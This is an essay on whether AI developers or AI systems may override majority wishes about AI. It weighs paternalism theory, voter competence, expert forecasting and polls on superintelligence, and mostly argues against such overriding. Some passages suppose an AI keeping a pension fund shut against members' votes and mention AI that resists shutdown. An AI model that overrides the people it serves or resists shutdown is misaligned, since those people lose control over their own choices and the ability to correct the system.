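# Is humanity mature enough to know what is good for it? The case for overriding majority wishes about AI, and the charge of paternalism

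## What is being claimed, and what would make it paternalism?

The immaturity argument is that humanity's collective judgement is currently too poor to follow on the largest questions about AI: whether to build very powerful systems at all, and what those systems should do once they exist. Its proponents conclude that developers, or the AI systems themselves, may sometimes have to act against the majority wish, meaning what most people now say they want in a vote or a representative survey. Critics usually reply that this is paternalism (interfering with people's choices without their consent, for their own good), and that paternalism towards billions of people at once is dangerous. The disagreement is part of a much older dispute in political philosophy about when anyone may stop an adult from making a mistake.

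A small invented case helps. Suppose a country hands the running of its national pension fund to an AI system. Two thirds of the members vote to draw out half their savings now. The system forecasts that most of those members will be poor at eighty and will wish they had left the money alone, and the firm that built the system agrees. The firm can let the system pay out, or it can have the system keep the fund shut. To justify keeping it shut, the firm needs three claims:

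1. The members' present judgement on this question is unreliable.
2. Some better judgement exists (the system's forecast, say, or what the members would think after a year of study), and the firm can identify it.
3. The firm, or its system, may act on that better judgement against the majority.

The general immaturity argument has the same form, with humanity in place of the members. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Members may be bad at planning for old age while the system's forecast rests on a worse guess about inflation, so nobody knows which judgement to trust. Even a forecast that everyone accepts does not settle who may act on it. A doctor knows more about your lungs than you do, but this does not entitle her to lock up your cigarettes. *SIGMA* (2026), which contains a written specification of how an AI model should treat its users, gives one reason not to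 accept the third claim: users, not the model, must live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. Even a long, accurate list of human follies supports only the claim that present judgement is unreliable.

"Against majority wishes" is also ambiguous. It can mean building AI that most people do not want, as when the government put an AI system in charge of the pension fund after its members had voted against doing so, or building AI that acts on something other than what most people want, as when the system keeps the fund shut. Either can happen without the other. An AI system that nearly everyone opposed might, once running, carry out every vote exactly, and a majority might happily choose a system that sometimes refuses them, much as people hire strict coaches. Opinion surveys can establish whether majorities oppose advanced AI, but the answer would not settle what an AI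 system should do with a vote it estimates to be a mistake.

### When interference counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y when three conditions hold together:

- X's act, or failure to act, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does this without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare (or keep it from falling), or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

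In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg reuses a simple case from his 1971 essay on legal paternalism. Mr. Roe asks Dr. Doe to prescribe a drug. The doctor refuses because the drug will harm Roe, and the law backs the doctor, so Roe cannot buy it elsewhere. This meets all three conditions for paternalism, because the refusal interferes with Roe, without his consent, to protect his health. The doctor would not be a paternalist in either of two variations. If Roe had begged the doctor last week to refuse him whatever he said today, the refusal would have his consent. If the doctor refused because Roe meant to slip the drug into someone else's drink, the refusal would protect another person.

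AI makes each condition harder to apply. Dworkin finds interference the hardest to define. He imagines a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. An AI model that declines a request may be more like this father than like a policeman. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines a version of this problem, namely whether the people who set an AI's norms coerce users who do not share them. Such coercion would be indirect, since it runs through the AI, but it can still be real. Whether it is depends partly on background conditions, which plausibly include whether the user can go elsewhere. A person with ten rival chatbots to choose from is under much less pressure than a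 person whose only pension depends on the system.

Dworkin's consent condition requires only that Y has not agreed. Y need not object, or even know. This matters for AI systems that steer people without their noticing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. Locking the pension fund would be guidance rather than imposition if the members had voted at thirty to lock it against their own later impatience, because the firm would be keeping a promise to them.

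Under the condition about motive, a firm that keeps the fund shut to protect its management fees is not being paternalistic. Neither is a developer that wants revenue, or fears that a rival will build an AI first, and so builds one that most people oppose. Critics who call this paternalism are mistaken, though it may be something worse.

### The unsafe bridge

Dworkin and Feinberg both discuss a case from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts across a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is possible and not certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him go, unless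 he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

The limit applies to the pension fund because the forecast is only probable and the firm has months to explain it. By Mill's rule, the firm should publish the forecast and then pay out. Most forecasts about AI also concern dangers rather than certainties, and many leave time for a warning. The bridge example therefore gives less support than it first seems to for overriding people who risk only their own interests.

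Feinberg turned Mill's case into a test of voluntariness. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and acts free of compulsion. Misinformation, drink, excitement and neurotic compulsion each make a choice less voluntary, and most choices fall between fully voluntary and fully involuntary. Soft paternalism permits interfering with a choice only when it is uninformed or otherwise not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Feinberg thought this doctrine was weak enough that Mill could have accepted it. Hard paternalism also permits overriding the informed, voluntary choices of competent adults.

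Roe's possible answers show when a soft paternalist may interfere. If he insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, so a soft paternalist can side with the doctor. If he says that he wants to be harmed, his answer is strange enough to justify stopping him while an impartial panel examines him. The panel should judge only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise, and if he convinces the panel that it is his, he is free to go ahead. The answer Feinberg found most troublesome is that the pleasure will be worth the risk. It may express a considered philosophy of life, and a state that could declare such a philosophy "sick" would hold powers it was bound to misuse.

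A defender of the immaturity argument could draw on Feinberg to claim the milder label. His list of what makes a choice less than voluntary includes "immature or defective faculties of reasoning". Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) explains that Feinberg came to hold that how voluntary a choice must be depends on how large and how irreversible the possible harm is. Few choices could be larger or harder to undo than handing wide powers to an AI system, so perhaps that choice requires more understanding than buying cigarettes does.

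One objection to the milder label is that later gratitude does not justify it. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking knowing full well that older people tend to regret having done so. Their choice is voluntary, so stopping them for the sake of their future selves is hard paternalism even if those future selves approve. The same applies to pensioners who will thank the firm at eighty, and to a humanity that will one day be glad it was overruled.

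The other is that "immature" can refer to different kinds of mistake. Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which corrects people's choice of means to their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. If the members have misread the life expectancy tables, the firm can claim to be helping them get what they already want. But the firm is replacing their values with its own if they have read the tables correctly and would rather have the money while they are young. Showing that people are ignorant does not justify overruling their values, which needs a separate defence.

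Showing that something is hard paternalism does not show that it is wrong. Arneson thinks that Feinberg's principled arguments against hard paternalism fail. He considers an absolute ban on it fanatical, because the good at stake for a person can be enormous and the interference very slight.

### Overriding a whole population

Roe is one man, but the pension fund has millions of members, a third of whom did not vote to withdraw. If the system keeps the fund shut, it restricts every member, but those who wanted it shut have little to complain about. In *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, Grill (2018) argues that a single act can be paternalistic towards some of the people it affects and not others. For example, product safety law stops everyone from buying dangerous chainsaws. Many customers are glad of this, and the state is paternalistic only towards the libertarian customers, who object.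 Grill doubts that asking whether the act as a whole is paternalistic adds much once we know who is restricted, who benefits and who objects.

Several philosophers did try to say whether an act as a whole is paternalistic. In the 1980s Arneson, Dworkin and Feinberg each held that a restriction is not paternalistic when a majority consents to it and it is for that majority's benefit, though it may be unfair to the rest. They were thinking of duelling bans and fluoridated drinking water. Their view doesn't clear the immaturity argument of the charge of paternalism, because in that argument the majority objects. One could add the converse rule that an act is paternalistic if it is paternalistic towards most people, but Grill finds a 50% cut-off arbitrary, since a restriction may matter little to most people and a great deal to a few.

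Some people also consent on behalf of others. Grill's earlier article *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009) tests a rule on which a group consents to a restriction if at least 70% of its members accept it out of self-interest. A community of 24 considers a ban on gambling. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sakes, two hardly ever gamble and support it for other people's sakes, and two love gambling and object. The self-interested share is 83%, so the group consents. Then five more people move in who hardly ever gamble and support the ban for other people's sakes. The share drops to 69% and the group no longer consents, although every newcomer supports the ban. That is absurd, but counting the altruists in full is no better, because people with nothing to lose could then give up the freedom of the two who object. Grill concludes that any acceptable rule must take account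 of people's motives and what they stand to gain or lose, as well as their numbers. In the case of AI, many who favour overriding the majority presumably trust their own judgement and worry about everyone else's, and their consent can waive only their own freedom.

Feinberg justified holding Roe back partly on the statistical ground that calm, normal people almost never choose to injure themselves for its own sake, so a man who does is probably not himself. That argument compares one person with the rest of the population. When most of humanity makes a choice, there is no separate population of calm, normal people to compare it with. Anyone who calls the majority's choice involuntary therefore needs other evidence, such as a specific factual error the majority is making.

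However, following the majority is not neutral either, because it can harm people who did not agree to it. Suppose the early withdrawals force the fund to sell its assets at a loss, and the members who stayed in pay for it. Keeping the fund shut for their sake would protect some members from others, which Dworkin's definition of paternalism does not cover. Mill allowed any number of people to regulate by mutual agreement matters that concern them jointly and concern nobody else. Decisions about powerful AI will rarely meet that condition, since they affect children and foreigners who had no vote. A majority vote is also not consent by the whole group. Grill points to medicine, where treatment needs the consent of the individual patient and a vote among patients could not replace it.

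### Learning what people value

All this assumes that someone must either obey the vote or overrule it. Value learning is an attempt to find a better option. It means building an AI that works out what people want or value from evidence, such as their choices, words and corrections, instead of following a fixed list of goals. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, starts from the fact that a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would act as its makers programmed it, which may be far from what they intended. For example, an instruction to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from the human body leaves out most of what the makers care about, including whose laboratories the machine may take over and what it may do to its test subjects. A value learner would have to learn the rest from the people around it, but it is unclear exactly what it should learn.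 Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, observes that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, and argues that the standard concept of preference is not an adequate definition.

Value learning does not remove the conflict. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide to the part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on this subject, describes an AI that learns values by hearing its owner call things "friendly". Such an AI might do something it does not expect its owner to call friendly, if the values it has learned support the act. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, deliberately allows the same conflict. In the pension fund example, the system might infer from decades of insurance purchases and anxious letters that the members value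 security in old age above almost anything. It might then keep the fund shut because of values they really hold, even though they would have voted to open it. Whether they had consented to this would depend on what they thought they were agreeing to when they handed the fund over.

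## Is humanity's collective judgement really immature?

Writers on dangerous technologies have compared humanity to a child or a teenager for decades. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the astronomer Sagan argued that a single radio message from another civilisation would show that a species can survive "technological adolescence", because the senders must have survived theirs. He was answering people who expected nuclear arsenals and food shortages to lead to collapse, and he meant the comparison hopefully, since adolescents usually grow up. Sagan was gloomier in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that humans will surely destroy themselves if they gain only power and not wisdom, and that a species "even slightly more violent, shortsighted, ignorant, and selfish" than the present one would almost certainly have no future.

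Ignorance, selfishness and shortsightedness are different faults. Information helps with ignorance but does little about selfishness, and a shortsighted electorate may need durable institutions more than instruction. The implications of the immaturity argument therefore depend on which fault its author has found.

### Which fault?

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and he notes that if this were an eighty-year life, humanity, at 200,000 years old, would be sixteen. That age is only an illustration, because it depends on the lifespan chosen. Humanity would be eight if measured against the almost two million years that Homo erectus lasted, and less than a week old if measured against the roughly one billion years that the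 Earth should stay habitable.

Ord's main evidence is historical, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, under depth charges and out of radio contact, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines, their agreement would have been enough to launch. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and Arkhipov refused. Meanwhile, officials in Washington were planning an invasion of Cuba without knowing that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons there to repel it. Ord estimates a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war.

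This is good evidence that humanity handles dangerous power badly, but no majority made any of these mistakes. A few officials and officers did, and a rule requiring one more person to agree prevented the worst of them. It is hard to conclude from this that fewer people should have a say. Ord himself calls for wisdom and better institutions. The Irish Times repeats his example of a weak one, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

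In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up Sagan's metaphor in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's "social, political, and technological systems" have the maturity to wield the power that AI will give them. He mostly blames institutions and incentives, complaining that some American policymakers deny that AI carries any risks and that the trillions of dollars at stake make even simple restraints hard to pass. His view of the public is more mixed. In a footnote he observes that ordinary people, unlike policymakers, do seem very concerned about AI, and he thinks they are right to worry about jobs and wrong to worry about water use. Elsewhere he warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He also sells the technology, which is a reason to check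 independently whether the worries he dismisses are misguided. His remedies are candour from those closest to the technology, export controls on chips and limited regulation. He considers stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable because others would build it anyway.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu blame human motivation. In *Unfit for the Future*, they argue that human beings do not by nature have a moral psychology that lets them cope with the problems modern conditions create (quoted in Andersson's 2014 *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to*). They have little hope that voting will make up for this, and remark that democracy seems likely to "bring history to an end" through failure (quoted in BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*).

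In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human moral psychology is poorly suited to people who can damage the whole planet. It suits the conditions in which humans lived for most of their history, when groups were small enough for everyone to know everyone and tools affected only their immediate surroundings. It is also easier to harm than to benefit. Anyone who drives through a town could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never be in a position to save as many. As destructive technology spreads, a tiny malicious minority becomes enough to cause disaster. Persson and Savulescu think education alone is probably insufficient, so they want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

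Their argument about harm does not show that majorities judge badly, because it would hold even if 99.9% of people were saints. The argument about evolved psychology does apply to majorities, but it also applies to everyone else, including philosophers and the staff of AI companies.

Moral error is a separate fault, since kind and well-informed people can still be wrong about right and wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that present-day Western society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing catastrophic when it is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. One of his arguments is by induction from past societies, nearly all of which had horrific moral blind spots and felt good about themselves. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished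 human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the one that got everything right.

His other argument supposes that someone is 95% sure that each of fifteen practices, such as how we treat animals or how many people we imprison, is not a moral catastrophe. If these fifteen claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. So a person can be confident about every practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe.

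The result depends on how the possible errors are related. If the fifteen beliefs were either all true or all false, the chance of having made no such error would be 95%. If no two of the beliefs could be false at once, the chance would be 25%. Williams expects the real chance to be below 46%, because a full list would be longer and many errors do exclude one another. For example, a society cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

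Williams's argument may be the strongest reason to distrust majority opinion on moral questions, but it is equally a reason to distrust anyone who would override that opinion with their own. He asks readers to imagine a society arranged as they think best, and says it too would probably contain a catastrophe. An AI developer that put its own morality in place of the public's would have fifteen doubtful beliefs of its own. Williams recommends research to uncover moral mistakes sooner, and savings and flexibility so that society can change course quickly when it finds one.

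### How much do voters know?

Much of this evidence concerns leaders, or the species in general. Political scientists have studied ordinary citizens more directly, mostly in the United States.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that ignorance is rational for most voters. One vote almost never decides a national election, so voters gain almost nothing by spending hours studying policy. Surveys confirm that many people know little about politics. In 2014, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 36% of Americans could name all three branches of their government. It is less clear that such gaps in knowledge produce bad votes. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated proposals for reforming car insurance, and the political scientist Arthur Lupia found that poorly informed voters who knew which proposal the insurance industry favoured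 voted much like well-informed voters.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan makes a more damaging charge, that the public's errors tend in the same direction. He compared the answers of about 1,500 members of the American public with those of 250 economists in a 1996 survey. The public blamed foreign aid, a very small part of the budget, for the economy's troubles, for example, while economists hardly did. Much of the gap remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security, ideology and other factors, so it is not fully explained by economists being richer or more conservative than other people. The adjustment cannot rule out that economists share mistakes of their own.

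Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), argue that voters punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is a run of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they estimate reduced President Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and found little sign that such attacks affect presidential elections. The evidence that voters are generally ignorant is strong, and Caplan's evidence that their errors about economics lean in one direction is fairly good, but the shark example probably shouldn't count as support. None of these studies tested judgement about AI, and American voters are a small part of humanity.

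### When poor judges make a good majority

People who each know little can still be accurate as a group. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox, collected at a livestock show in Plymouth. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

The French mathematician Condorcet had proved a related result about voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, of which exactly one is correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

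$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The majority's chance of being right is the sum of the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. As the electorate grows, that chance rises towards certainty if each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority right, 101 voters | Majority right, 1,001 voters |
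|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 56 will be right on average, and chance will typically shift that number by about five. The majority will therefore be wrong only about one time in six. If each voter is right 45% of the time instead, the majority will be wrong about five times in six.

Ignorance alone does little to make a majority unreliable. Suppose 11 of the 101 voters know the answer and the other 90 toss coins. The coin-tossers' votes roughly cancel out, and the majority is right about 88% of the time. But if those 90 lean slightly the wrong way, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 23% of the time. This is why Caplan's finding matters more than Somin's. To show that a majority is unreliable on some question about AI, a critic needs evidence that people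 lean the wrong way on that question, not just a survey showing that they can't explain how a chatbot works.

Defenders of majorities have a problem too, because real voters are not independent. Suppose 21 of the 101 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, which is right 55% of the time, and the other 80 decide for themselves. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to about 58%, because the 21 votes are now either all right or all wrong together. A chatbot could have the same effect if a fifth of the electorate consulted it.

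Misleading evidence can make a majority vote less accurate than one voter picked at random. Suppose that on half of all questions each voter is right 70% of the time, and on the other half a widely believed mistake lowers this to 40%. A voter picked at random is then right 55% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the straightforward questions but right only about 2% of the time on the misleading ones, which averages to about 51%. Adding more voters lowers this slightly further.

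The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The question "Can the operators shut this system down?" has one, but it is much less clear that "How much risk should we accept for faster medical progress?" does, because the answer depends partly on what the people who bear the risk care about. When a question has no such answer, the figures above give no reason to trust a majority or to overrule it.

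### Immature compared with whom?

Suppose voters are right only 45% of the time on some question about AI. That is a reason to follow someone else only if someone else is right more often. The obvious candidates are experts and the people who build AI.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reported tens of thousands of forecasts collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average the forecasters did worse than simple statistical rules, though they clearly beat a group of undergraduates. Specialists did little better than well-read outsiders. Knowledge seems to help a good deal at first and then much less.

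Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, checked the forecasts that had come due. The experts had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which one did that July. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups erred in the same direction, and Condorcet's result fails when errors are shared in this way. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions also did not predict their views on the risk of human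 extinction, so the track record cannot yet show whose long-run view deserves more trust.

In other cases experts have expected too much of AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks. Machine-learning experts predicted that AI tools would cut the time needed by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools. Later tools are better, but the experts were predicting the effect of tools that were already available.

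Experts' answers can depend on wording, too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers as a group gave an even chance by 2047. Asked the same about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

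AI developers tend to predict advances too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Ten months later he claimed only that it was writing "much of the code" at Anthropic. He was right that AI would write more code but wrong about how soon, at least for the world at large. Unlike most voters, developers also have money and reputation at stake in these forecasts.

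An engineer knows more about AI than a random voter and is the better person to ask whether a system has a security flaw. But the immaturity argument holds only if some group also judges better than the public on the largest questions, such as whether to build very powerful AI at all. On these questions, the available records show that experts have a much smaller advantage than their technical knowledge would suggest.

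### A child without parents

A parent is entitled to take matches away from a four-year-old partly because the parent was once a child and knows roughly how growing up goes. Comparing humanity to a child gets much of its force from that experience, but nobody has seen a civilisation grow up. No earlier example therefore supports the claim that some group or machine is humanity's adult.

Nick Bostrom's version of the comparison, in *Superintelligence* (2014), acknowledges the gap. It concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that they soon far exceed human abilities. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his line that humans facing this prospect are like "small children playing with a bomb". Chace's *Book review superintelligence* quotes the passage in which he says a sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room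 and contact the nearest adult. Bostrom adds that there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult in sight. If so, the comparison supports putting the bomb down, but not letting one child take charge of it because he says he is more mature than the others.

Sagan did imagine mature civilizations on other planets, and he thought a message from one might contain instructions for the "passage through adolescence to maturity". But the aliens he imagined would have no power to make humanity do anything. He stressed that people would be free to ignore the message, and he compared receiving it to going to school.

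A superintelligent AI might be a better candidate for the adult in that it would be here and could know far more than any person, but knowledge is only part of what makes an adult's judgement trustworthy. Amodei worries that an AI might take moral ideas from its training to extremes and decide, for example, that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals.

The comparison is also weak because most humans are adults. A group of adults can make childish decisions because its voting rules are bad or its newspapers publish lies, even if none of its members thinks like a child. Calling the whole group a child makes this easy to forget, and colonial governments also called the adults they ruled children.

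The comparison remains useful only on the question of learning from mistakes. Teenagers usually learn from theirs because they live through them. Ord observes that existential risks (those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential) allow no second chances, so societies cannot manage them by trial and error. This is a strong reason for care with irreversible steps, and it applies as much to handing authority to a supposedly wiser minority as to the mistakes of a majority.

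### Harris and the freedom to fall

If the fault lies in people's motives, one remedy is to improve those motives. Persson and Savulescu propose doing this by biological methods, and the bioethicist Harris (2010) objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, where he quotes their view that a safe and effective version should be compulsory. He takes his main argument from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", so a person who could not choose wrongly would not be choosing the good.

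He also doubts that the treatment would work. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other people, and education, law and public disapproval have already reduced it a great deal without drugs. A drug that dulled strong aversions might also dull those that are necessary for morality, such as a woman's aversion to a man who tortured her brother.

Persson and Savulescu reply to the argument from freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even though prior causes fully determine whether they do what they think good, then a treatment that makes them do it more often leaves them as free as a naturally decent person is now. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines the choice, then the treatment cannot fully determine it either, and people keep the freedom to fall. A kind person finds it almost impossible to torture a cat, and nobody thinks her less free for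 it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* adds that Milton's line shows at most that people are capable of acting well. As Harris admits, they often fail to, so there is room for improvement.

The reply seems right about freedom as long as the treatment leaves people able to reason and act for reasons. But it does not settle who decides which motives count as better, and we would need to settle that before a compulsory treatment began. If Williams is right about blind spots, whoever designed the treatment could easily make a blind spot permanent.

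The dispute later turned to a case closer to AI, an imaginary computer called the God Machine that predicts people's decisions and blocks the ones that would lead to atrocious acts. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the machine, arguing that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom it takes away. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to try to be good counts as moral enhancement. On one common definition it does not. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that restricting only someone's freedom of action may leave all their immoral motives intact.

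The God Machine's restrictions are not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because they protect victims from other people. But they do not make anyone more mature. An AI system that blocked a dangerous majority decision would similarly leave voters knowing no more than before and wanting the same things, so it would have to block them again at the next vote.

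## Do majorities oppose advanced AI, and is building it anyway paternalism?

The American public currently favours caution about AI. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most oppose building superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it is safe. Very few want to stop AI altogether. If powerful AI is like Mill's unsafe bridge, most of the public is reluctant to cross, while developers insist that the bridge will probably hold.

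### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to put the overall majority in doubt. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result from February, when 63% said "too quickly", 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it to be faster and 16% were not sure.

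People can want AI to slow down without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken between 16 and 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop completely. It is hard for the US to slow down and still outpace China unless China slows down too. When pollsters make people choose, a large majority choose caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% said that developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split of eight in ten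 to two in ten among voters polled by Fox News.

Questions about superintelligence are rarer. The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published. The firm questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The firm then sorted them by their answers:

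- 64% were "not bought in". This group combines the 30% who thought such AI should never be developed with people who would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.
- 16% were "bought in". They would let companies develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible.
- 16% were somewhere in between.

A year later the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. This doesn't show that outright opposition rose from 30% to 58%, because the 58% can include people who oppose companies building superintelligence today but would accept it once it is proven safe. The earlier survey did not count those people among the 30% who said never.

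Voters were already cautious about AI in 2023. That August, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took this as a sign that "normal people are much more cautious" than elites. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in the institute's poll a month later, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Poll questions have changed too much since then to show whether opposition has grown.

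Evidence about the rest of the world is thinner and more varied. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. Americans and Italians were the most worried, at 50%, and South Koreans the least, at 16%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reproduced in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. These questions concern everyday products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence. The nearest thing to a direct test of attitudes to superintelligence outside America is probably a January 2025 YouGov poll for the British campaign group ControlAI, in which 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter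 than humans. There is good evidence that most Americans want AI to slow down, but nobody knows what most of humanity wants.

### How much the answers can bear

Support for restrictions depends on how the question is worded. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about AI oversight in several ways, and its *AI Safety Majority* reports support ranging from 59% to 78%. Some questions also combine several proposals. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 25% opposed it. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter might have said yes because she opposed machines that resist being shut down, whatever she thought of the pause.

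Some respondents agree with almost anything. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support of any option in this group, so at least a few must have supported both. Other respondents have no view and say so when asked. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer.

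A poll's sponsor matters more for the findings on superintelligence than for those on the pace of AI development. Pew, AP-NORC and CBS News have no obvious stake in the result, and all three found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast or want it slowed. The polls about banning or preventing superintelligence mostly come from groups that want restrictions. Groups with other aims ask different questions and get milder answers. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful in future and 39% expect it to be more harmful. The majority against superintelligence is probably real, because it is large and has turned up repeatedly since 2023, but its size is uncertain.

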